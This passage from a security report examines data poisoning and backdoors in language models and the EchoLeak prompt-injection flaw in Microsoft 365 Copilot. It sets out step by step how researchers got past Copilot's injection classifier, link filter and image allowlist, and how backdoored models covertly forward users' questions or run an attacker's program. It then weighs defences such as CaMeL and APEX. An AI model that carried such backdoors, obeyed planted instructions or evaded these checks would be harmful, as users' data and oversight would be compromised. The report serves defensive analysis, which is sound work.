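| Pre-training data | Anyone who can get text onto websites that developers collect | Possibly the model's developer, hardly ever its customers | The developer trains again without the poison; a customer can only change models |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff and contractors who label examples, and publishers of ready-made datasets and models | Analysts who compare verdicts with what really happened | Delete the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning from a clean copy of the model |
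| Document store | Staff, suppliers of threat reports, and outsiders whose text the company's software collects | An analyst who opens the source of an answer | Delete the document, rebuild the search index and recheck the answers that relied on it |

### An experiment with 250 documents

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pre-training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few attackers could plant.

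Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

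The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. They compared the models' output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

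The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a tiny share of the training data for either the smallest or the largest model.

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |

The largest model was trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Results were also similar in the runs with half and double the usual data.

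The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that could do real harm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

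### What a fixed number does to a risk estimate

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model trained on 12 billion tokens, and the supplier increases the training data to 260 billion. If the attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker would now need about 5,400 documents, and the supplier could reasonably lower its estimate of the likelihood. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, 250 are still enough and, in NIST's terms, the chance that an attempt does harm does not change. The chance that somebody manages to plant the documents may even rise, because a larger collection draws on more websites.

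Removing poisoned documents therefore helps much more than diluting them with clean text. Under the fixed-number rule, ten times as much clean text gives no protection, while a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant 2,500 for 250 to get through. A filter that catches 99% raises this to 25,000, which is a real obstacle, though an attacker with software to write the documents might overcome it.

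The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The rule also fails for some kinds of poison. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a particular person, country or religion. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A commenter on their post offered the plausible explanation that ordinary examples counteract a general change of attitude but not a response to a rare phrase, because the phrase never occurs in them. For a risk estimate, this means that clean data gives some protection against a general bias but little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

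### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make an attack work that would otherwise have failed. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, which were made without the German instruction and for users with other names or no name, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

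Longer training does not explain the change. The researchers trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and it still gave no German answers. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4%.

Their explanation is that clean data supplies a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training has no way to tell which one goes with German. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the only thing that distinguishes the poison. A simple statistical model expresses this as a formula for the fraction L of the trait that the trained model picks up:

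L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent training's tendency to keep the model close to its original state. They act like extra clean examples that contain only the task (a) or only the name (c). With the researchers' illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000 and q = 1, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% however much there is. This agrees with the experiment, in which the German answers fell to zero when general instructions replaced the clean number lists.

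The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B solely on examples in which a model was instructed to game its tests and did so. Under the same instruction, Qwen3-8B then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions. The rate was 15.7% when a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were clean.

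All the language models in these experiments were small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. They have not tested pre-training or the full fine-tuning of larger models. The result still undermines the common procedure of training a small test model on a contractor's batch of examples, finding nothing wrong and adding the batch to the rest of the training data. The backdoor could appear only when a model is trained on the combined data, so the team has to test that model too.

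### Would a harmful backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that gibberish is very different from sabotage, and that every commercial model goes through several more stages of training after pre-training. They did not test whether their backdoors survive those stages, but when they continued pre-training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language to German slowly weakened. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives more evidence that later training can disable a backdoor. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 training examples of refusals (2%) planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it.

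*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmful backdoors can survive later training on clean data. The researchers trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, to plant a backdoor that would download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a certain kind of file path. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. The success rate rose with model size across the three models, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

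The amount of poison was much larger, however, because a share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, with a rare trigger placed in other text. The largest agent then ran the program on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Since all three models read the same amount of text, the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this kind of behaviour. A risk assessor can't assume that 250 documents would produce a surviving, harmful backdoor, but an attacker may still be able to poison 0.1% of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used pre-training dataset.

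Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor if the backdoored behaviour earns a reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models occasionally forwarded users' questions to an attacker's server. This happened at most 0.2% of the time, too rarely for an ordinary test to find. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on clean data. Because the server returned correct answers, forwarding a question earned more reward than trying to answer it, and the forwarding rate rose to 40–98% on the training questions and 13–30% on new ones.

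This attack requires a training system with internet access and a strong enough initial backdoor. With less poison, reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor. Safety training also blocked one variant, in which the server added an advert to its answers. Haiku refused to repeat the advert but kept forwarding questions. A security team would have good reason to worry about the forwarding, because the forwarded text could contain the team's alerts.

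### An alert classifier with a blind spot

Few defence teams pre-train a model, but many could fine-tune one or download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained two small open models to label alerts harmless or malicious. Their synthetic dataset had 850 harmless and 150 malicious alerts, and they poisoned it by adding 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless. Both poisoned models then scored 82.7% on the ordinary test and labelled every malicious alert from Alice harmless. Before fine-tuning, the models had scored 18.0% and 17.3%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have seen a big improvement.

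Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret this as a targeted backdoor, but the results would also be consistent with the poisoned models labelling every alert harmless. A model that did this would score about 85% on such data and would also dismiss every alert from Alice. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, as expected if they gave every alert the same label. One of them had scored 17.3% before training, when it never labelled any of Alice's alerts harmless. Its two scores add up to 100%, as they would if it had labelled every alert malicious before training and harmless afterwards. The paper does not report how often the poisoned models missed attacks on other users, which would show which explanation is correct.

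On either reading, a team should measure the share of real attacks that the model dismisses, broken down by user, machine and type of alert, because overall accuracy barely reflects missed attacks when most alerts are harmless. Even the models trained on clean data dismissed 20% and 71% of Alice's malicious alerts.

### Threat reports that outsiders can write

The alert assistant's document store is the easiest of the three assets to poison. The defence team might expand it from its own incident notes to include threat reports, which describe attackers' methods and list the addresses and domains they use, and response guides, which explain what to do about each kind of alert. Because the team needs to hear about a new attack within hours, much of this material comes from company blogs, public code collections and shared feeds, where an intruder can also publish.

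Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, demonstrated the simplest case. Before a hypothetical attack, the attacker published a blog post that falsely described a domain as part of a legitimate update service and advised readers to suppress alerts about it. When someone asked an assistant about the domain, it found the post and answered that the domain was benign. One post was enough because no other document mentioned the domain. The attacker needed no access to the company's network and gave the model no instructions.

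*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) measured how often security agents believe poisoned reference documents. The agent had to work out whether and how a given software weakness could be exploited, and it could search 8,651 write-ups on such weaknesses. The researchers supplied one false write-up per case. On 11 real vulnerabilities, the results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended mainly on what other information the model had.

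| Vulnerabilities | Cases | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented before the model's training ended | 3 | 0 |
| Published after training ended | 8 | 7 |

Park and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can check. It rejected a false claim when the program's code contradicted it. When the code didn't settle the question, the outcome depended on the model's own knowledge, and Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. The agent accepted false claims about how an outside component behaves when it runs, because it had nothing to check them against. When no correct document competed, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro also accepted the false claims in all nine practice exercises they were given.

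These agents were looking for ways to attack, but a defender asks the same question before deciding what to repair first. An assistant given a false write-up might report that a new flaw in the mail server is harmless because a built-in protection blocks it, leading the team to postpone the update. Later models' training data will cover the eight recent vulnerabilities, but it won't cover the next one in its first few days, when a false report does the most harm.

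An attacker who can predict users' questions needs to plant fewer poisoned entries. In a test on assistants that write code, *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that seven poisoned entries, about 0.075% of the store, were enough when the attacker knew what users would ask. Without that knowledge, the attacker had to poison a version of every entry to do similar damage. Intruders have this advantage against a security team because they cause the alerts and can therefore predict what the assistant will look up.

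Experts can't be relied on to spot fake reports. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a study in which professional threat hunters were as likely to judge a fake report true as a real one. The study had only ten participants, but even an expert has little evidence for judging a well-written report about an unknown domain. Models can also be misled without an attacker, and *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists outdated advice and conflicting reports among the causes.

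### Controls for each asset

The most useful control on a model from a supplier is to limit what it can do. A customer can't inspect the pre-training data, and ordinary tests are little help in detecting poisoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size). Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a command to do harm, so Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, restricting its permissions and having a person approve risky commands, though they did not test these measures. Blocking the alert assistant's connections to unknown servers would stop it from forwarding alerts to an attacker, even if nobody discovered the backdoor.

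Fine-tuning data needs a provenance record of where each example came from, who labelled it and when. Intel's method already counts this information as part of the dataset. If one contractor turns out to be dishonest, the team can use the record to find and remove all of that contractor's examples, though the record can't detect poison itself. Filtering by content is less dependable. Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly what their attack was, had it check every example three times, and removed any it flagged even once. The attack still worked, and paraphrasing all the answers didn't stop it either.

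The team should also keep a clean copy of the model from before each round of training. Going back to that copy is better than training further on good data, which weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor only slowly and made Lai and colleagues' much stronger. For the same reason, the team has to repeat its tests after every stage. The tests should record the model's tool use as well as its answers. Lai and colleagues ran a standard safety filter over 409 training transcripts, and it flagged 13, none of which involved the attacker's server. A language model asked to look for problems flagged 22, only one of them correctly.

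Restricting who can write to the document store is the protection for it with the strongest experimental support. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that isolates a private store from public content, and none of the poisoning attacks tried on it succeeded on any of four datasets. A security team can fully restrict writing to its response guides, which only a few named people need to edit. It should also stop the assistant from saving its own summaries as incident notes without review, because an instruction injected into one log entry could otherwise become a permanent reference document. Dehghantanha and Homayoun go further and count the software that builds the search index, along with the model's weights and the stored passwords, among the components on which the whole system's security depends.

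Threat reports can't be closed off in this way, because their value lies in coming from outside. Digital signatures help a little, because they show who published a report and that nobody has changed it since, so an attacker couldn't pass off a false report as a well-known company's. But a signature doesn't show that the report is true, and the attacker in Jia and colleagues' example could have signed the false blog post under their own name.

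Jia and colleagues propose AuthRank, a system that scores documents by adapting PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A document scores higher if later documents build on it, especially if those documents score highly. Its score falls as it ages and rises if its authors have a good record. The assistant fetches twice as many passages as it needs, then keeps those with the highest scores. With scoring, the assistant no longer called the attacker's domain benign, and instead answered that it didn't know. On a general set of questions with one to five poisoned documents each, accuracy improved by about 10 to 15% in most cases.

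The security test used only about 300 excerpts and five questions besides the one about the domain, and the attacker did not try to raise the false documents' scores. The method also scores a true report of a new attack as badly as a fake if the report's author is unknown, because no other documents support it. The researchers did not measure this effect. A team could have an analyst check low-scoring reports while still letting those reports raise alarms.

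Instructions to the model can enforce part of this. Park and colleagues told their agent to separate claims it could check from claims it couldn't. The agent then almost never accepted the false claim in five exercises where it had always done so before. However, it could rely on the program's code in those exercises, and the instruction can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. Fetching several sources helped when a correct one was available. The researchers therefore recommend passing a decision to a person if it depends mainly on one claim that the agent can't verify. The alert assistant could treat a single outside report the same way as a visitor's own explanation in a log, as insufficient reason to close an alert.

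Rollback works better for documents than for models, provided the assistant records which documents it used for each verdict. Suppose a false report stays in the store for 30 days while the assistant closes 3,000 alerts a day. Deleting the report protects future verdicts, but the 90,000 alerts already closed remain in doubt. If the records show that the assistant consulted the report for only 40 of them, an analyst can recheck those in an afternoon.

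## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and designs that limit such a leak

A planted document can corrupt an assistant's answer. It can also get the assistant to send the contents of confidential files to an attacker, if the assistant can read those files and its answers can trigger requests to the internet. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker do this with a single email.

Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, answers an employee's questions using RAG over the email, files, internal websites and chat history that the employee can open. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack found by Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group. An outsider could get text into the model's prompt by emailing the employee. If Copilot fetched the email while answering a later question, the text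 could lead it to pick out sensitive information and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click on anything.

Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores describe the product in general and don't account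 for the data Copilot can read at a particular company.

Microsoft stated that no attacker had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. This rests largely on Microsoft's word. Customers would have struggled to check, because the stolen data left through one of Microsoft's own services and Copilot's answer did not mention the email.

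*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, that leaked email. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Labs had a version of the attack that needed no click.

### Where the boundaries failed

The attack crossed four trust boundaries in turn.

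| Boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| From the outside email to the prompt | A classifier trained to detect injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| From the email to the internal documents beside it in the prompt | Nothing that could bind the model | The model applied the email's instructions to the documents |
| From the model's answer to the employee's screen | A filter that removed links to outside sites | It recognised some ways of writing a link and missed others |
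| From the screen to the internet | A list of approved sites from which the page could load images | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites on request |

Aim Labs calls the failure at the second boundary an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to use trusted data. Ravia compares it to an old weakness in conventional systems, where a program with few rights gets one with more rights to open files for it.

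Only the first safeguard was a trained model. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary code, and both failed because their rules did not cover every case. EchoLeak shows that writing a safeguard in ordinary code does not guarantee that it will work.

Layers of defence also protect less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because an attacker who can work on one layer at a time faces separate problems, each of which may be fairly easy. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90% of random attempts, only one attempt in a thousand would pass all three. Aim Labs instead worked through the layers in turn. It got past the classifier, then past the link filter with a link that needed a click, then replaced the link with an image, and then searched the approved sites for one that would pass the request on. Its first choice required the employee to accept an invitation,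 so it kept looking.

### Access decided how much could leak

An outsider could influence Copilot's answer by email, as with the document-search system that Intel analysed. More seriously, the image request also let the outsider read part of the prompt. According to Ravia, the prompt held the conversation so far, any documents Copilot had fetched and details such as the user's name. One leak could expose only what Copilot had gathered for that conversation, but leaks over many conversations could expose up to everything Copilot could read for that employee.

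The wording of the email affected whether the attack worked, but no wording could extract a file that Copilot couldn't open. The asset to value was therefore everything the employee could access. Suppose a personnel manager's Copilot can read 20,000 staff records, a leaked record costs €100, and the chance of a complete leak in a year is 5% (all invented figures). The expected yearly loss is 0.05 × 20,000 × €100 = €100,000. If 18,000 of the records concern people who left years ago and the company moves them out of Copilot's reach, the expected loss falls to €10,000. To achieve the same reduction, a filter would have to stop nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks and keep doing so as attackers changed their wording.

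Ravia says that no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Customers could not repair Microsoft's filters, but they could have reduced the loss by limiting which files their employees, and so Copilot, could open.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three, and removing any one would have prevented the theft.

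Copilot could not answer questions about the company without private data, and it would miss most correspondence with customers without outside email. The way to send data out was the easiest of the three to give up, because Copilot rarely needs to load an image from an unknown website. But designers can easily overlook such a route, since few people think of displaying a picture as sending data.

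Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the test into a design rule and credits both Willison's version and a similar policy for the Chromium browser. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes inside the company.

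The two tests can give different results for the alert assistant, which reads intruders' text and confidential logs. If its tickets stay inside the company and it cannot contact outside servers, it passes Willison's test, which covers only the confidentiality of the logs, and an intruder can't use it to steal data. Meta's test also covers the integrity of the verdict, and the assistant fails it because it can close alerts.

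Both versions are quick to apply, but they don't account for how valuable the data is. An agent that can read only a harmless calendar fails the same way as one that can read every contract, so a team still needs a list of valued assets to decide which failures to fix first.

### The German and French principles

In August 2025, two months after EchoLeak became public, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) issued joint zero-trust guidance on designing LLM systems, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). Under zero trust, no user, device or program gets access merely for being inside the network, and the system checks each request separately.

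BSI and ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025) sets out six principles. They are voluntary and do not prescribe particular technologies, so their effect on a flaw like EchoLeak depends on how strictly a company applies them.

| Principle | What it would mean for Copilot | Effect on EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Check who is asking, and grant only the access the task needs | Limited: the attacker never logged in, but narrower access would have meant a smaller leak |
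| Input and output restrictions | Control what reaches the model and what its answers may contain | Stopped, if the rule had removed every outside address from the answers |
| Sandboxing | Isolate parts of the system from each other and from the internet | Stopped, if the isolation had covered the window that shows the answers |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Record activity, raise alarms and intervene | Limited: an alarm could have prevented later leaks but probably not the first |
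| Threat intelligence | Follow reports of new attacks and adjust the defences | Missed: nobody had reported this chain of flaws, although the 2024 leak was a warning |
| Awareness | Teach staff about the risks | Missed: the employee had nothing to click and little to notice |

Authorisation usually covers a system's users, and in that respect Copilot worked as intended. It admitted only employees and showed each employee only what that person had permission to open. But it did not check whether the sender of an email had any right to direct a search of internal files. Extending authorisation to anyone whose text Copilot reads would have stopped the attack.

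Sandboxing only the language model would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the model never contacted the internet. It produced text, and the browser made the request that leaked the data. A threat model that shows the assistant as a single component would hide this difference between the model and the browser.

Monitoring can also miss such a leak, because the company's network records would have shown a browser contacting a Microsoft service, which happens all day in an office that uses Microsoft's software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a case that is even harder to detect, ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send inbox data to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the customer's records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no sign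 of a public attack campaign.

ANSSI's own summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), also recommends human supervision of critical decisions. This is sensible for closing alerts about a payment system, but it would not have helped against EchoLeak, because few companies would class displaying an answer as a critical decision.

### How CaMeL handles an email

To apply authorisation to text, software must track where each piece came from. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, does this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

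1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It doesn't see the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label saying where the text came from.
3. A second model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
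4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email. Labels of this kind, which CaMeL calls capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule. If the recipient is already trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker wrote the email and included two instructions, one to forward the company's accounts and one giving a false address for Bob. The forwarding instruction has no effect because, although the second model might obey it, that model has no tool for forwarding anything and the program contains no such step. The other instruction can change Bob's address, but the new address is labelled as coming from an untrusted email, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

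In 2023, Willison proposed separating the model that has tools from the model that reads untrusted text. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that this separation alone would not catch the false address, because the plan would stay the same while the data passing through it changed. The labels and the interpreter handle that case.

The labels would have been essential against EchoLeak. An employee's question about a project would produce a harmless plan to search for documents, summarise them and show the summary. The model that writes the summary has to read the attacker's email together with the internal documents, so it could still put a secret in an image address while every step followed the plan. CaMeL would stop the leak only if someone had thought to add a rule that treats loading an outside image as sending data.

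DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that people must write and maintain these rules, and that users asked for approval too often may start to approve everything, including the false address.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, chat workspace, bank account and travel service. In the attack trials, the emails, web pages and other material the agent reads contain planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reran CaMeL on the benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, and a few attacks succeeded against it. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another competing design, also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

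SecureClaw's researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, a competing design, and had to adapt its code to their set-up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of performance in the original evaluation as comparatively modest and identifies a practical reason why results may differ. An ordinary agent reads a tool's output before choosing how to use it, but CaMeL's planning model must write the program before it receives any output, so the tool descriptions have to state exactly what form the output will take. AgentDojo's standard descriptions do not, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to get reasonable results.

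Part of this drawback would remain even with perfect descriptions, because some tasks depend on what the agent discovers along the way. An analyst's assistant that investigates an alert may find an unfamiliar program in one log, then search other computers for it, then look up the account that installed it. A planner can write branches for foreseeable results into its own program, but not for a discovery that nobody expected.

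CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A loss of that size might be acceptable for an assistant that handles payments, but it would be harder to justify for one that summarises public news, where a successful attack would do little damage.

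### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects one agent, but a company may use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

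The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted because it came from the coordinator, which was its user. Although all three agents followed their rules, the messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the details to the outsider.

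The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that some user request can let untrusted data shape an agent's plan in any system where agents call each other in a hierarchy, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass one tool's results to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The coordinator would tell the messaging agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", and the content would travel in a sealed variable that the planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

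The team converted AgentDojo into tasks for several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model under each arrangement.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

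Every attack that got past the individual copies of CaMeL used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped all of them, but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. These tests used no rules about where data may flow, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' plans. They do not show how well CaMeL would prevent a leak like EchoLeak, which can happen without a change to the plan.

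Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, instead put four defences around ordinary agents. Their six agents analysed company filings. One coordinated the work, and the others retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. They tried 14 routes of attack, 50 times each. Without the defences, 43% of attacks through tool outputs succeeded, compared with 31% through messages between agents, 28% through manipulation of the coordinator and 19% through direct input from a user.

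The four defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters between agents, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication. Together they cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. The published results for the four groups of attacks average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, so the exact final figure is uncertain. The reduction is large either way.

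Message signing seems to get too much credit. Paul and Nandy report that it cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because an attacker cannot forge a signature. But an attacker who has deceived an agent doesn't need to forge one, because the agent will sign the poisoned message itself. In the job-applicant example, the coordinator's signature would have been valid. The record of where the message's contents came from could help if the receiving agent acted on it, but the study does not separate its effect from the signature's.

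The limits on tools are more convincing. An agent without permission to run code can't run it, no matter how thoroughly an attacker deceives it, and the researchers saw no attack bypass these permissions.

The study used three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate for each route. The researchers refined their attacks against the agents' written instructions but did not adapt them to the finished defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 4.2% of the time. They did not report how many ordinary tasks the system still completed. Their filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical run, about 30% of runs would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

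### Checking the action

CaMeL's labels have to follow data through every step. *APEX* (2026), a design from October by researchers at Tsinghua University and eight other institutions, mainly checks the agent when it acts or releases an answer. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and specifies where each detail, such as a recipient or an account number, may come from.

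When the agent proposes an action, a first check tries to derive every detail from the contract and the recorded tool results, and blocks the action if it can't. In one example, the task calls for bank details from one selected row of a table, but planted text causes the agent to add a second recipient and account numbers from other rows. APEX blocks the message because the contract allows neither addition.

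As a second check, APEX replaces some untrusted text with decoys, which are unique codes that have no legitimate use in the task. If a code appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that the user's request did not call for, and APEX blocks the action. The agent can then continue from a cleaned record of its work, so a blocked attack does not always end the task.

APEX reduced the attack success rate to 0% on five benchmarks, 0.56% on a sixth, and 0% in three tests with attacks adapted to the defence. Its stated guarantee holds only if the contract represents the request correctly, the records of tool results are accurate, and a language model correctly interprets any relation in the contract that several values could satisfy. The model can choose only among values that ordinary code has already allowed, which limits the damage from a mistake but does not rule one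 out. APEX also covers only registered tools, so an overlooked route for data to leave, such as an image request, could remain open.

The researchers exclude harm that occurs within an authorised action. If a user asks for a reply to an email and the attacker influences only the reply's content, APEX will send it. The alert assistant has the same weakness, because it can give a false verdict without taking any forbidden action.

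### Filters, training and limits outside the model

Some developers expect better training and filters to solve prompt injection, and results from recent models make that expectation reasonable. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, with no special design around either model. If later models match GPT-5.5's result, a company may wonder why it should accept fewer completed tasks for protection it no longer needs.

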